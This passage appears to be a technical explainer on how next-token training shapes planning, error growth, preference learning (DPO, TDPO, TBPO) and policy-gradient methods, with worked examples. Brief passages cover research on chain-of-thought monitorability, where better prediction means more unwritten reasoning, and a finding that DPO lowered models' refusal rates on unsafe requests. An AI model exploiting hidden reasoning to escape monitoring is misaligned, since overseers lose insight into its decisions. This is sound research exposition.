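| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens didn't improve results on the full-size Sudoku, so extra tokens alone don't explain latent lookahead's gain there. But latent lookahead also lets the model perform more operations in sequence, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of training on future tokens. The mazes remained hard with every method.

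*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model that learns to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. The model solved close to 100% of path-star graphs of every shape tested. The paper also reports that three methods that teach lookahead by training a model to predict several future tokens made its next-token predictions worse.

### Do errors grow with length?

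A popular argument against autoregressive models is that their errors must compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a 200-token output contains no error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. For 1,000 tokens it is 0.004%. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the model in their task fails differently, by going wrong at the first real choice. A model with a small chance of error at every step may still have learned a good plan, and a procedure that checks the model's output and backtracks could recover that plan.

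The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the error rate per token stays the same however long the outputs are. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under certain conditions it falls as outputs get longer. They study imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Next-token training is a special case, with tokens as the actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

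expert's average reward − learner's average reward ≤ 8 × R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward an output can earn, N is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of complete examples. The length of the output does not appear in the bound. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the learner loses at most about 0.015 in reward for outputs of any length.

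By the chain rule, minimizing the next-token loss also fits the distribution over whole outputs, and the error shrinks as n grows. The learner's text is identical to the expert's until the first deviation, so the chance of ever deviating is the same whether we follow the learner's text or the expert's. The proof covers the worst case, in which one deviation forfeits the entire reward. If the learner deviates in 10% of outputs, its average error rate is about 0.05% per token for outputs of 200 tokens and 0.005% for outputs of 2,000.

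The result has three main conditions. The candidate policies must include the expert, the total reward must not grow with length, and the policy must use the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does, so that longer outputs don't require more candidates. If the expert acts partly at random, the guarantee is weaker because the loss in reward shrinks only roughly as 1/√n, though it still doesn't depend on length.

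The theorem is consistent with the path-star results. For a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, log N can be far larger than the number of training graphs (200,000), so the bound may guarantee nothing. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy that fits the data best.

Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction with outputs of different lengths. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same or shrank as the length increased from 50 to 500 steps. They also trained a transformer to close sequences of nested brackets in the right order, and there the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. One measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, increased with length, but this supports their explanation only indirectly.

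*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecification, where no candidate matches the expert. This arises when a network is too small for what it has to learn. The language of formulas and solutions is an extreme case, because no network of practical size can compute the right probabilities for it.

Suppose that 99.9% of documents use American spelling throughout and 0.1% use British spelling throughout, and that a model is too limited to remember which spelling it has been using. It would do best to use American spelling practically always, which would match 99.9% of documents. But next-token training penalizes the model for every British word in the rare documents, so it learns to use British spelling for 0.1% of the words that differ. The model's documents then mix the two spellings about 1% of the time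 if they contain ten such words, about 10% if they contain 100, and 63% if they contain 1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this pattern can occur in general. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions over whole outputs are identical and grows as they diverge. Even when the best available model has a small error, next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger by a factor proportional to the output's length, up to the maximum. In the worst case, the model may learn nothing useful even though a good one is available. They describe changes to the loss that prevent this worst case and keep the growth roughly proportional to length. They also prove that no method based on adding up losses for individual tokens can do better in general.

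Another statistical method avoids the growth with length, so the training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the method takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for a simplified class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length.

So errors need not compound, but they can when the model is too limited for the task. In the spelling example, a reward for consistent spelling across the whole output would push the limited model towards using American spelling every time, which the next-token loss does not do.

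For plans, the number of tokens matters less than the number of requirements and whether the model can repair mistakes. A travel plan with 20 independent requirements, each met 95% of the time, would be entirely correct 36% of the time, however short it was. A model that books the museum for the wrong hour can still move the boat trip if it notices the conflict. Exposure bias can make such repairs harder to learn.

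One remedy in imitation learning is to let the learner act and have the expert mark what it should have done at each step. Foster, Block and Misra prove that, in general, this doesn't improve on copying recorded examples if the policy uses the same parameters at every step and the candidate policies include the expert's. They also construct cases where interaction helps enormously, such as when the learner can visit an informative situation that the expert always avoids.

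### Planning inside trained models

Researchers can also look for planning inside a trained model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

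The researchers then altered this activity to test whether it affected the writing. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The change affected the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the model was using the planned ending to choose earlier words.

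This is direct evidence that a locally normalized model can look ahead, although only over one line. It doesn't show that next-token training alone produced the ability, because Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained afterwards to be a useful assistant. But next-token training on ordinary text does reward looking ahead, since the middle of a line is easier to predict if the model has already worked out the likely rhyme. The path-star task doesn't reward planning in this way, because its later steps are easy to predict without a plan.

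More recent evidence connects next-token loss to a model's internal reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied OpenAI's models at several stages of training. For base models, which have had only next-token training, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 8 is the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architectural changes also helped.

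draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before each token.

Models that predict the next token better thus tend to do more internal reasoning, which would be surprising if the training taught only shortcuts. The correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, since a larger network may improve both. A model can also solve a problem internally without looking ahead. For example, it may need several steps to combine facts from the prompt without planning how its answer will continue. Writing a travel plan does require lookahead, because the model must leave room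 for activities it has not yet written down.

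## What does a preference between two whole answers teach each token?

A comparison between two answers records only which whole answer people preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains next-token probabilities on such comparisons alone. If the comparisons cover the possible outputs well enough, every token can end up with the right probability, which takes into account the ways the answer could continue. But real datasets cover very few of the possible outputs, and DPO can then learn to favor the preferred answer in each comparison while making good answers less likely.

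### How the partition function cancels

The optimum of the KL-regularized objective is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO solves this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward, which we can read off any policy by comparing its probabilities with the reference model's. The second contains the partition function, which has too many terms to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, this leaves

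u = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)]

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−u))]

The fraction in the loss is the probability, computed from the implicit rewards, of the choice people made. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so u is 0 and the probability is 1/2.

The gradient of this loss pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down, both with weight β / (1 + exp u), which shrinks as the model separates the two answers. Because both pushes act on shared parameters, a training step can still make y⁺ less probable. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in y⁺ gets the same weight, whether it is a crucial word or a comma.

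If two answers start with the same words, those words cancel out of the comparison. For example, if the rejected answer about the used car mentions only the inspection the car passed in March, and the preferred answer repeats this and adds a sentence about the inspection it failed in June, the comparison trains only the choice to continue and the words that follow. If two answers differ from the first word on, one comparison can't show which differences mattered. The model has to learn that from other comparisons where the same words occur in different combinations.

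### Each token's share of the score

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the implicit reward means for a single token. With rewards divided by β, as before, their result is

log [π(t | h) / p_ref(t | h)] = r(h, t) + soft(h followed by t) − soft(h)

Under the optimal policy, a token's log-ratio is its immediate reward plus the change in soft value it causes. This follows from taking logarithms in the formula for next-token probabilities.

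In the two-token example, the output aa gets log(7/6) for its first token and log(12/7) for its second, for a total of log 2. The output bb gets log(5/6) and log(6/5), for a total of 0.

| Output | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| ab | 0.15 | −1.25 | −1.10 |
| ba | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.41 |
| bb | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Each total is the output's reward minus log 3, the soft value of the prompt. The totals for aa and bb differ by log 2, so people should prefer aa to bb two times out of three. The exponentiated rewards, 6 for aa and 3 for bb, give the same rate.

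These numbers are shares of a whole-output score, so we can't read them as judgments of single tokens. The first token, a, has a positive share even in ab, the worst of the four outputs, because its share reflects the tokens that could follow it rather than the one that did. The second token, b, has a positive share in bb, where it is the better way to finish after a slightly worse start, but a large negative share in ab.

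The used-car example shows how a literal reading could mislead. The sentence about the March inspection is true, but its log-ratio is −0.92 because answers that open this way often omit the June failure. If the answer goes on to mention June, that part has a log-ratio of 2.15, which brings the total reward to 1.23. An honest answer that opens with the June failure has the same total reward, but all of it comes from the opening.

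### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose we choose any function Φ of the prefix, with a value of zero for finished outputs, and change every token's reward to

r(h, t) + Φ(h followed by t) − Φ(h)

This is called potential-based shaping. When we add up the new rewards along an output, the potentials all cancel except −Φ(x), which is the same for all answers to the prompt. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also preserves every preference between complete answers.

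So comparisons between whole outputs can't determine how an output's reward divides among its tokens, however many we collect. DPO's log-ratios are the division we get when Φ is the soft value. They are convenient because they translate directly into a policy, but the comparisons don't identify them as the tokens' true rewards.

With few comparisons, even the policy is undetermined. Suppose people choose aa over bb two times out of three and never see ab or ba. Any policy that makes aa twice as probable as bb then has the lowest possible loss. That includes the target, which gives them probabilities of 6/12 and 3/12, and also a policy that gives aa 2%, bb 1% and the other two outputs together 97%. A globally normalized model trained on the same comparisons would be just as undetermined.

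### Two experiments with a summarizer

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and introduced two errors, changing the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The wrong words received low implicit rewards, while the rewards of the other words hardly changed.

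This is encouraging because the model had learned only from comparisons between whole summaries, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples. The example doesn't rule out that DPO merely made the model more confident than the reference model, which would also give improbable words such as "250k" low ratios.

In the second experiment, Rafailov and colleagues searched for summaries with a high probability under the DPO policy. If the policy is optimal, its log-probabilities already include the soft values, so searching for probable text is the same as searching for text with a high reward, after the penalty for departing from the reference model. On 256 test posts, beam search with five candidates raised the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one, by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate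 fell. They interpret this as over-optimization, in which the search exploits errors in the learned reward.

### Losses built at the token level

Several researchers have tried to give each token a more direct training signal. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the whole-output objective with one for each prefix. Its method, TDPO, scores a token by the average reward that would follow if the reference model wrote the rest of the answer, and balances that score against a divergence penalty at the same prefix.

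Each prefix now has its own partition function, and the preferred and rejected answers pass through different prefixes, so the partition functions don't cancel as they do in DPO. Zeng and colleagues remove them by measuring each token against the average token at its prefix. The resulting loss adds one term to DPO's. For each answer, they sum how far the policy has moved from the reference model at every prefix, and the term is the difference between the two sums. Their second version, TDPO₂, halves this term and uses it only to restrain changes along the rejected answer.

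TDPO applies preferences to whole answers but assumes that an answer's reward is a sum of token rewards. This doesn't restrict the possible rewards, since the last token can be assigned the entire reward. TDPO also assumes that the reference model will finish the text, and this assumption does affect what the model learns. In the two-token example, the average reward is 0.90 after either *a* or *b*, so TDPO's objective leaves the probability of *a* at 1/2, while the whole-output target raises it to 7/12. In the used-car example, TDPO's objective gives the March opening a probability of 10% instead of 32%, because the reference model would seldom go on to mention June, although the trained model would do so far more often.

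On a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, TDPO₂ reached an accuracy of 67.33%, compared with 59.43% for DPO. TDPO₂'s answers were also more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 against 3.2. But *TGDPO* (2025), a later paper that proposes a rival method, reports that TDPO performs very close to DPO.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that people's preferences apply at every token position. If people prefer one answer to another, the paper's method, TBPO, treats the fifth token of the first answer, for example, as preferable to the fifth token of the second, each given its own prefix. A correction accounts for one prefix already being better than the other. TBPO-Q trains a small extra network to estimate this correction, and TBPO-A computes it from the divergence between the policy and the reference model.

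The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

| Starting model | DPO | TDPO | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.30 | 58.41 | 60.95 | 60.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.24 | 67.91 | 70.38 | 70.50 |

TBPO's loss also has a different shape from DPO's. That alone doesn't explain the gain, because an earlier method that applies the same family of losses to whole answers scored below DPO on both models.

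The assumption about prefixes is still doubtful for whole-output preferences. TBPO calculates the probability that one answer beats another by multiplying its probabilities of winning at each position. With its advantage scores, aa beats bb with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and bb beats aa with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In the remaining half of cases, each answer wins at one position and neither wins as a whole, although people always pick one.

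TBPO also stops comparing at the end of the shorter answer. Suppose the preferred answer about the car is the rejected one plus a sentence about June that discloses the failed inspection. TBPO then trains at most the choice between stopping and starting another sentence, and the words that disclose the failed inspection get no training signal from this comparison. Nguyen and colleagues call the method a surrogate and acknowledge that naively splitting a preference into local decisions could favour tokens that are plausible locally but bad for the whole answer. Their benchmark results show that it can be useful in practice, but most of the benchmarks test short answers or knowledge, not honesty or coherence over a long text.

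### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They tested it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability to words including "No" and "Never".

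This happens because the network computes every token's score from the same hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. It multiplies the hidden state by a separate list for each token in the vocabulary, so changing the hidden state changes the scores of all tokens at once.

Suppose the hidden state is one number, and each token's score is that number multiplied by the token's own, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". The initial probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. Increasing the hidden state is the quickest way to raise "No" relative to "Never". If it increases by 2, the score of "No" falls by 2, that of "Never" falls by 4, and that of "Yes" rises by 2. The probabilities become 25%, 0.2% and 75%, so the model now mostly answers "Yes". The loss has still fallen, because "No" is now 133 times as probable as "Never", up from 18 times.

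Shared parameters cause this shift. If every token had an independent score, a small training step on this comparison would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave the rest unchanged, so "No" would gain probability. Limited data also contributes, since a comparison between "No" and "Yes" would have penalized the shift. Local normalization can't be the cause, because local and global normalization are the same calculation for one-token answers.

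Some loss of probability is normal even for a perfectly trained model, so the important question is which outputs gain it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the log-ratios, averaged over outputs from the reference model, equal −KL(p_ref, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the two-token example, the average is −0.20 at the optimum. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers first, which makes those answers typical of its outputs, so their average log-ratio has to fall too. The argument relies only on probabilities summing to one, so it applies equally to global models.

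Razin and colleagues show that wrong answers can gain probability in a realistic setting. They had two models write pairs of answers to unsafe requests and trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never". On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

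They then scored each pair by how similar the hidden states of its two answers were, summed over all tokens and adjusted for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall. Adding a loss term that rewards the probability of the preferred answer also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. A locally normalized model could therefore learn the preference from better-chosen pairs.

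### Longer answers, larger sums

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small errors can accumulate with length. If every token's log-ratio is too high by 0.01, a 50-token answer gains 0.5 and a 500-token answer gains 5. This may partly explain why beam search with many candidates produced such long summaries, though Rafailov and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. A reward model that outputs one number for the whole answer doesn't sum over tokens, but it can still learn to favour length if the people who compared the answers favoured longer ones.

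Length also affects likelihood displacement. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues identified as most harmful, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Hidden states within a model tend to point in similar directions, so a long rejected answer adds many terms that lower the preferred answer's probability.

A common way to stop long answers from dominating merely through their length is to divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. SimPO, a popular variant of DPO that drops the reference model, does this. However, the division breaks the derivation of DPO. If one answer has 20 tokens and the other 100, the partition function contributes β log Z(x)/20 to one side and β log Z(x)/100 to the other, and these terms no longer cancel. Dividing by length can also reverse a ranking. For example, a 100-token answer with an average log-ratio of 0.02 has a total of 2, while a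 20-token answer with an average of 0.05 has a total of 1, so the longer answer ranks higher by total but lower by average.

A length-normalized loss therefore has a different target, which may still be an improvement if the comparisons are biased towards length. Nguyen and colleagues report that models trained with TBPO, which averages its loss over positions, beat models trained with DPO and TDPO on a length-controlled measure and produced shorter answers. They tested this on 200 prompts, and TBPO differs from the other two methods in more than its treatment of length.

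Of the failures discussed here, this one is most closely tied to producing text token by token, because the chain rule turns the reward into a sum over tokens. Local normalization doesn't cause the failure, since a globally normalized model that scored an answer by adding up token scores would accumulate errors in the same way.

### Reading a reward from the tokens or from the whole answer

A developer can rank answers with the implicit reward instead of a separate, explicit reward model. The explicit model starts from the same network and learns from the same comparisons, but computes one number from the hidden state at the end of the answer. In the 2025 paper with the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, Razin and colleagues ask why the implicit reward is often less accurate than the explicit one.

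In a simple test, researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four answers that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

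The explanation resembles the one for "No" and "Never". Updating an explicit reward model changes a new answer's reward according to how similar the answer's hidden state is to those of the training pair, and hidden states largely reflect meaning. With an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers contain, so an update can lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one but uses different words. For one-token answers and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on tokens it hasn't seen in training, whereas an explicit one can.

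They also trained both kinds on real preference data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly. "Same meaning, new wording" includes paraphrases and translations for the chat data, and another set of problems for the mathematics data.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
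| General chat | Same meaning, new wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Same meaning, new wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models were thus worse when the wording changed, but ten points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues don't settle why they had that advantage. They ruled out two other explanations for the weakness with changed wording. Explicit models didn't develop it when trained on the hidden states of all the intermediate tokens, and implicit models still had it after the reference model was removed from their reward.

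The proof for one-token answers again rules out local normalization as the cause. The problem comes from giving each vocabulary item its own parameters and training them on few examples. In practice, though, local normalization is linked to these separate parameters, because a model that normalizes over its vocabulary at every step needs a score for every token. An energy-based model can use a single score for the finished text, so it can generalize as an explicit reward model does.

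### Why train a reward model first?

Developers can train a policy directly with DPO, or first train an explicit reward model and then use it to improve the policy on answers that the policy samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why the second procedure usually works better, even though the reward model learns from the same comparisons and can't add information to them. The paper proves that the two procedures have the same optimum if the reward models and policies can express the same rewards, optimization is exact and the policies include the optimal one.

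They tested the two procedures on summaries of Reddit posts, with the same starting model, data and optimizer. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. The two-stage version beat ordinary DPO. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the original comparisons, without new human judgments.

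Swamy and colleagues then examined several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage hardly helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from more training examples. Reward models that scored the whole summary directly predicted held-out preferences better than those that added up token log-probabilities, and adding the reference model made the token-based models' predictions worse. The whole-summary models were also better at picking the best of many samples.

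They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a reward model needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs to learn the right direction at every junction. In the formula above, the soft values are part of every token's log-ratio, so DPO has to learn them along with the reward. A network may learn the simple reward from a limited number of comparisons. The second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

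If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Two experiments are consistent with that prediction. With summaries of only two words, where little can follow the first token, the second stage improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It also brought no improvement when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary. Writing is no harder than judging in that case, because a model has to know the human summary to judge the overlap, and could then write it out.

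The explanation also predicts that the gap would close with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues could not confirm this, because the gap stayed between 10 and 12 points across the dataset sizes they tried.

Razin and colleagues dispute part of the argument. In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment, implicit reward models that couldn't write a cycle still judged answers slightly better than explicit ones did. Razin and colleagues therefore attribute the lower accuracy of implicit models elsewhere to reliance on particular tokens. They accept that the difference between judging and writing may still explain why policies trained with DPO write worse answers. Their result is thus stronger evidence against Swamy and colleagues' account of why token-sum reward models rank answers badly than against the case for a second stage.

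Local normalization is not the cause in either account. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the better and worse policies were both locally normalized models of the same size and design, so the model could represent a better policy than the one DPO found from the original pairs.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that either two-stage or direct training can do better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent the truth. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, the second stage optimizes the policy for the wrong reward, an error that direct training avoids.

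## How does a reward for a whole output update the model?

A reward for a whole output changes the probability of every token in that output, with the same weight. Most of the tokens did not affect the reward, but the changes to their probabilities cancel out over many samples. This makes the updates noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the output. Samples from an older version of the model cause another problem, and researchers disagree about how to correct for it.

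### The same reward for every token

A policy's average reward is the sum of π(y | x) × R(x, y) over all outputs. Training raises it by following its gradient, written ∇, which gives the direction in which to change each of the network's parameters. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇ average reward = average of R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x), over outputs drawn from π

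We estimate the policy gradient by sampling outputs, scoring each one, and averaging the reward times the gradient of log π(y | x). The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a person's rating or the result of a software test. By the chain rule of probability, log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, so the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token's term.

After any prefix, the probabilities of the possible next tokens always sum to one, so the gradients of their log-probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, sum to zero. If the choice of token doesn't affect the final reward, its average contribution to the update is therefore zero. If it does, the average update favours tokens that lead to higher rewards when the policy writes the rest. The update therefore takes account of how the output could continue, even though the algorithm never computes the value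 of a prefix.

Suppose a model answering a question about the used car makes two independent choices, with probability 1/2 for each option. It mentions the failed June inspection or omits it, and it writes "the car" or "this car". The reward is 11 if the answer mentions June and 10 if it doesn't. (Such numbers are realistic because a reward model's zero is arbitrary.) Each choice has its own parameter, and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is 0.5 for the first option and −0.5 for the second. The table gives the update from each possible sample, first with the raw reward and then after subtracting the average reward, 10.5.

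| Sampled answer | Raw: June | Raw: wording | Minus 10.5: June | Minus 10.5: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions June, "the car" | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mentions June, "this car" | 5.5 | −5.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Omits June, "the car" | −5 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Omits June, "this car" | −5 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both versions give the same average updates, which correctly make mentioning June more likely and leave the wording unchanged. But with raw rewards, single samples give updates of about 5 in either direction, so estimating the average of 0.25 with a standard error of 10% would take about 44,000 samples. After the subtraction, every sample gives exactly 0.25.

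The number we subtract is called a baseline. If it doesn't depend on the sampled output, it leaves the average update unchanged, because it multiplies gradients that average to zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the mean reward is usually not the baseline that makes updates least noisy, because longer outputs have larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

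A baseline can't remove the noise in the wording. If an answer contained 1,000 irrelevant choices like this one, their combined noise in a single sample would be about 0.25 × √1000, or 7.9, which is 32 times the useful update. Dividing the reward more finely among tokens could reduce this noise.

With a KL penalty, the reward becomes r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]. At the globally normalized optimum, this quantity is the same for every output (log 3 in the two-token example), so once we subtract the baseline, no sample changes the model. The optimum is therefore a fixed point of an algorithm that adjusts only next-token probabilities.

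### Learning from older samples

Generating text is slow, so developers often sample a large batch of outputs and make several updates from it. After the first update, the model being trained is no longer the one that produced the samples. The importance ratio corrects for this by weighting each output by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. An output that has become twice as likely therefore counts double.

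Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, uses a separate ratio for each token. It multiplies the ratio by the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the token is than the average choice at that point. A second network, the value model, supplies these estimates. PPO also clips the ratios, so with a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is more than 20% likelier than when the model sampled it, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it is more than 20% less likely.

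Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the value model is usually about as large as the policy and hard to make reliable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use one. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, but each token still has its own importance ratio.

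### Which importance ratio?

Per-token ratios are exact for a slightly different objective. According to Han and Hu, these ratios correct the choice of each token, but the text before it still follows the old policy's distribution, and the token's value still depends on how the old policy would have continued.

Suppose an output earns a reward of 1 if two choices are both right and 0 otherwise. The old policy gets each choice right half the time, so its average reward is 0.25. A new policy that gets each right 90% of the time averages 0.81. The per-token objective estimates only 0.65, because it adds the gain from improving the first choice alone (0.2) to the gain from improving the second alone (0.2). The missing 0.16 comes from improving both together. This is a weakness because whole-output preferences depend on such interactions, but the error is small when the policies are close. If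 the new policy gets each choice right 51% of the time, the true average is 0.2601 and the per-token objective gives 0.26. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token objective and the true average reward have the same gradient at the policy that produced the samples. Training on each new batch starts from that policy.

The exact correction is the ratio for the whole output, which is the product of its per-token ratios, so small differences compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000, and that one output would outweigh the rest of the batch.

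Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the Qwen team at Alibaba published in July 2025, takes the n-th root of the product for an output of n tokens. In this example, that gives 1.01. GSPO applies this ratio to the whole output and clips at that level too. Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. They also argue that a per-token ratio based on a single sampled token can't correct a distribution. This second argument is weak, because training averages over many outputs, and Han and Hu show that the average is exactly right for the per-token objective.

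The root makes GSPO stable, but the resulting weight no longer corrects for the change of policy. An output of 1,000 tokens that has become three times as likely gets a weight of 1.001 instead of 3. GSPO's main effect is therefore to exclude some outputs from the update. In the team's experiment, the clipping limits were 0.0004 above 1 and 0.0003 below. At 1,000 tokens, a good output stops contributing once its probability has risen by about 49%, and a bad one once its probability has fallen by about 26%.

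Zheng, Liu and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, making four updates from each batch. With the same amount of computation, GSPO reached higher training accuracy and higher scores in competition mathematics and programming, although it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. They report these results only as curves, without a table of final scores. The model was a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts (the experts) for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text had changed, which made the per-token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed routing replay, a workaround that reuses the earlier choice of experts, but GSPO did not. The Qwen team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

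Five months later, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), from the same team and with the same first author, defended per-token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They write each ratio as 1 + δ. When the δs are all small, the product of the ratios is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δs, so the per-token objective is a first-order approximation to the true objective for the whole output. Their experiments used a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With fresh samples, the plain policy gradient with per-token ratios was the most stable method. The ratios here corrected only for numerical differences between the generation and training software, but training collapsed quickly without them. With older samples, training needed both clipping and routing replay to stay stable. Dividing each output's update by its length made the results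 worse. GSPO's gradient includes such a division, but they didn't test GSPO itself, so the two papers don't settle which method is better.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, recommend a compromise called CTPO, which weights each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. CTPO drops the ratios of later tokens because they average 1 and mostly add noise. The table shows the weight on token 100 of 1,000 when every token has become 1% more likely.

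| Ratio | Weight on token 100 | What it corrects exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Per token (PPO, GRPO) | 1.01 | The choice of this token |
| Cumulative (CTPO) | 2.70 | The text up to and including this token |
| Full product | 20,959 | The whole output |
| Length-normalized product (GSPO) | 1.01 | Nothing |

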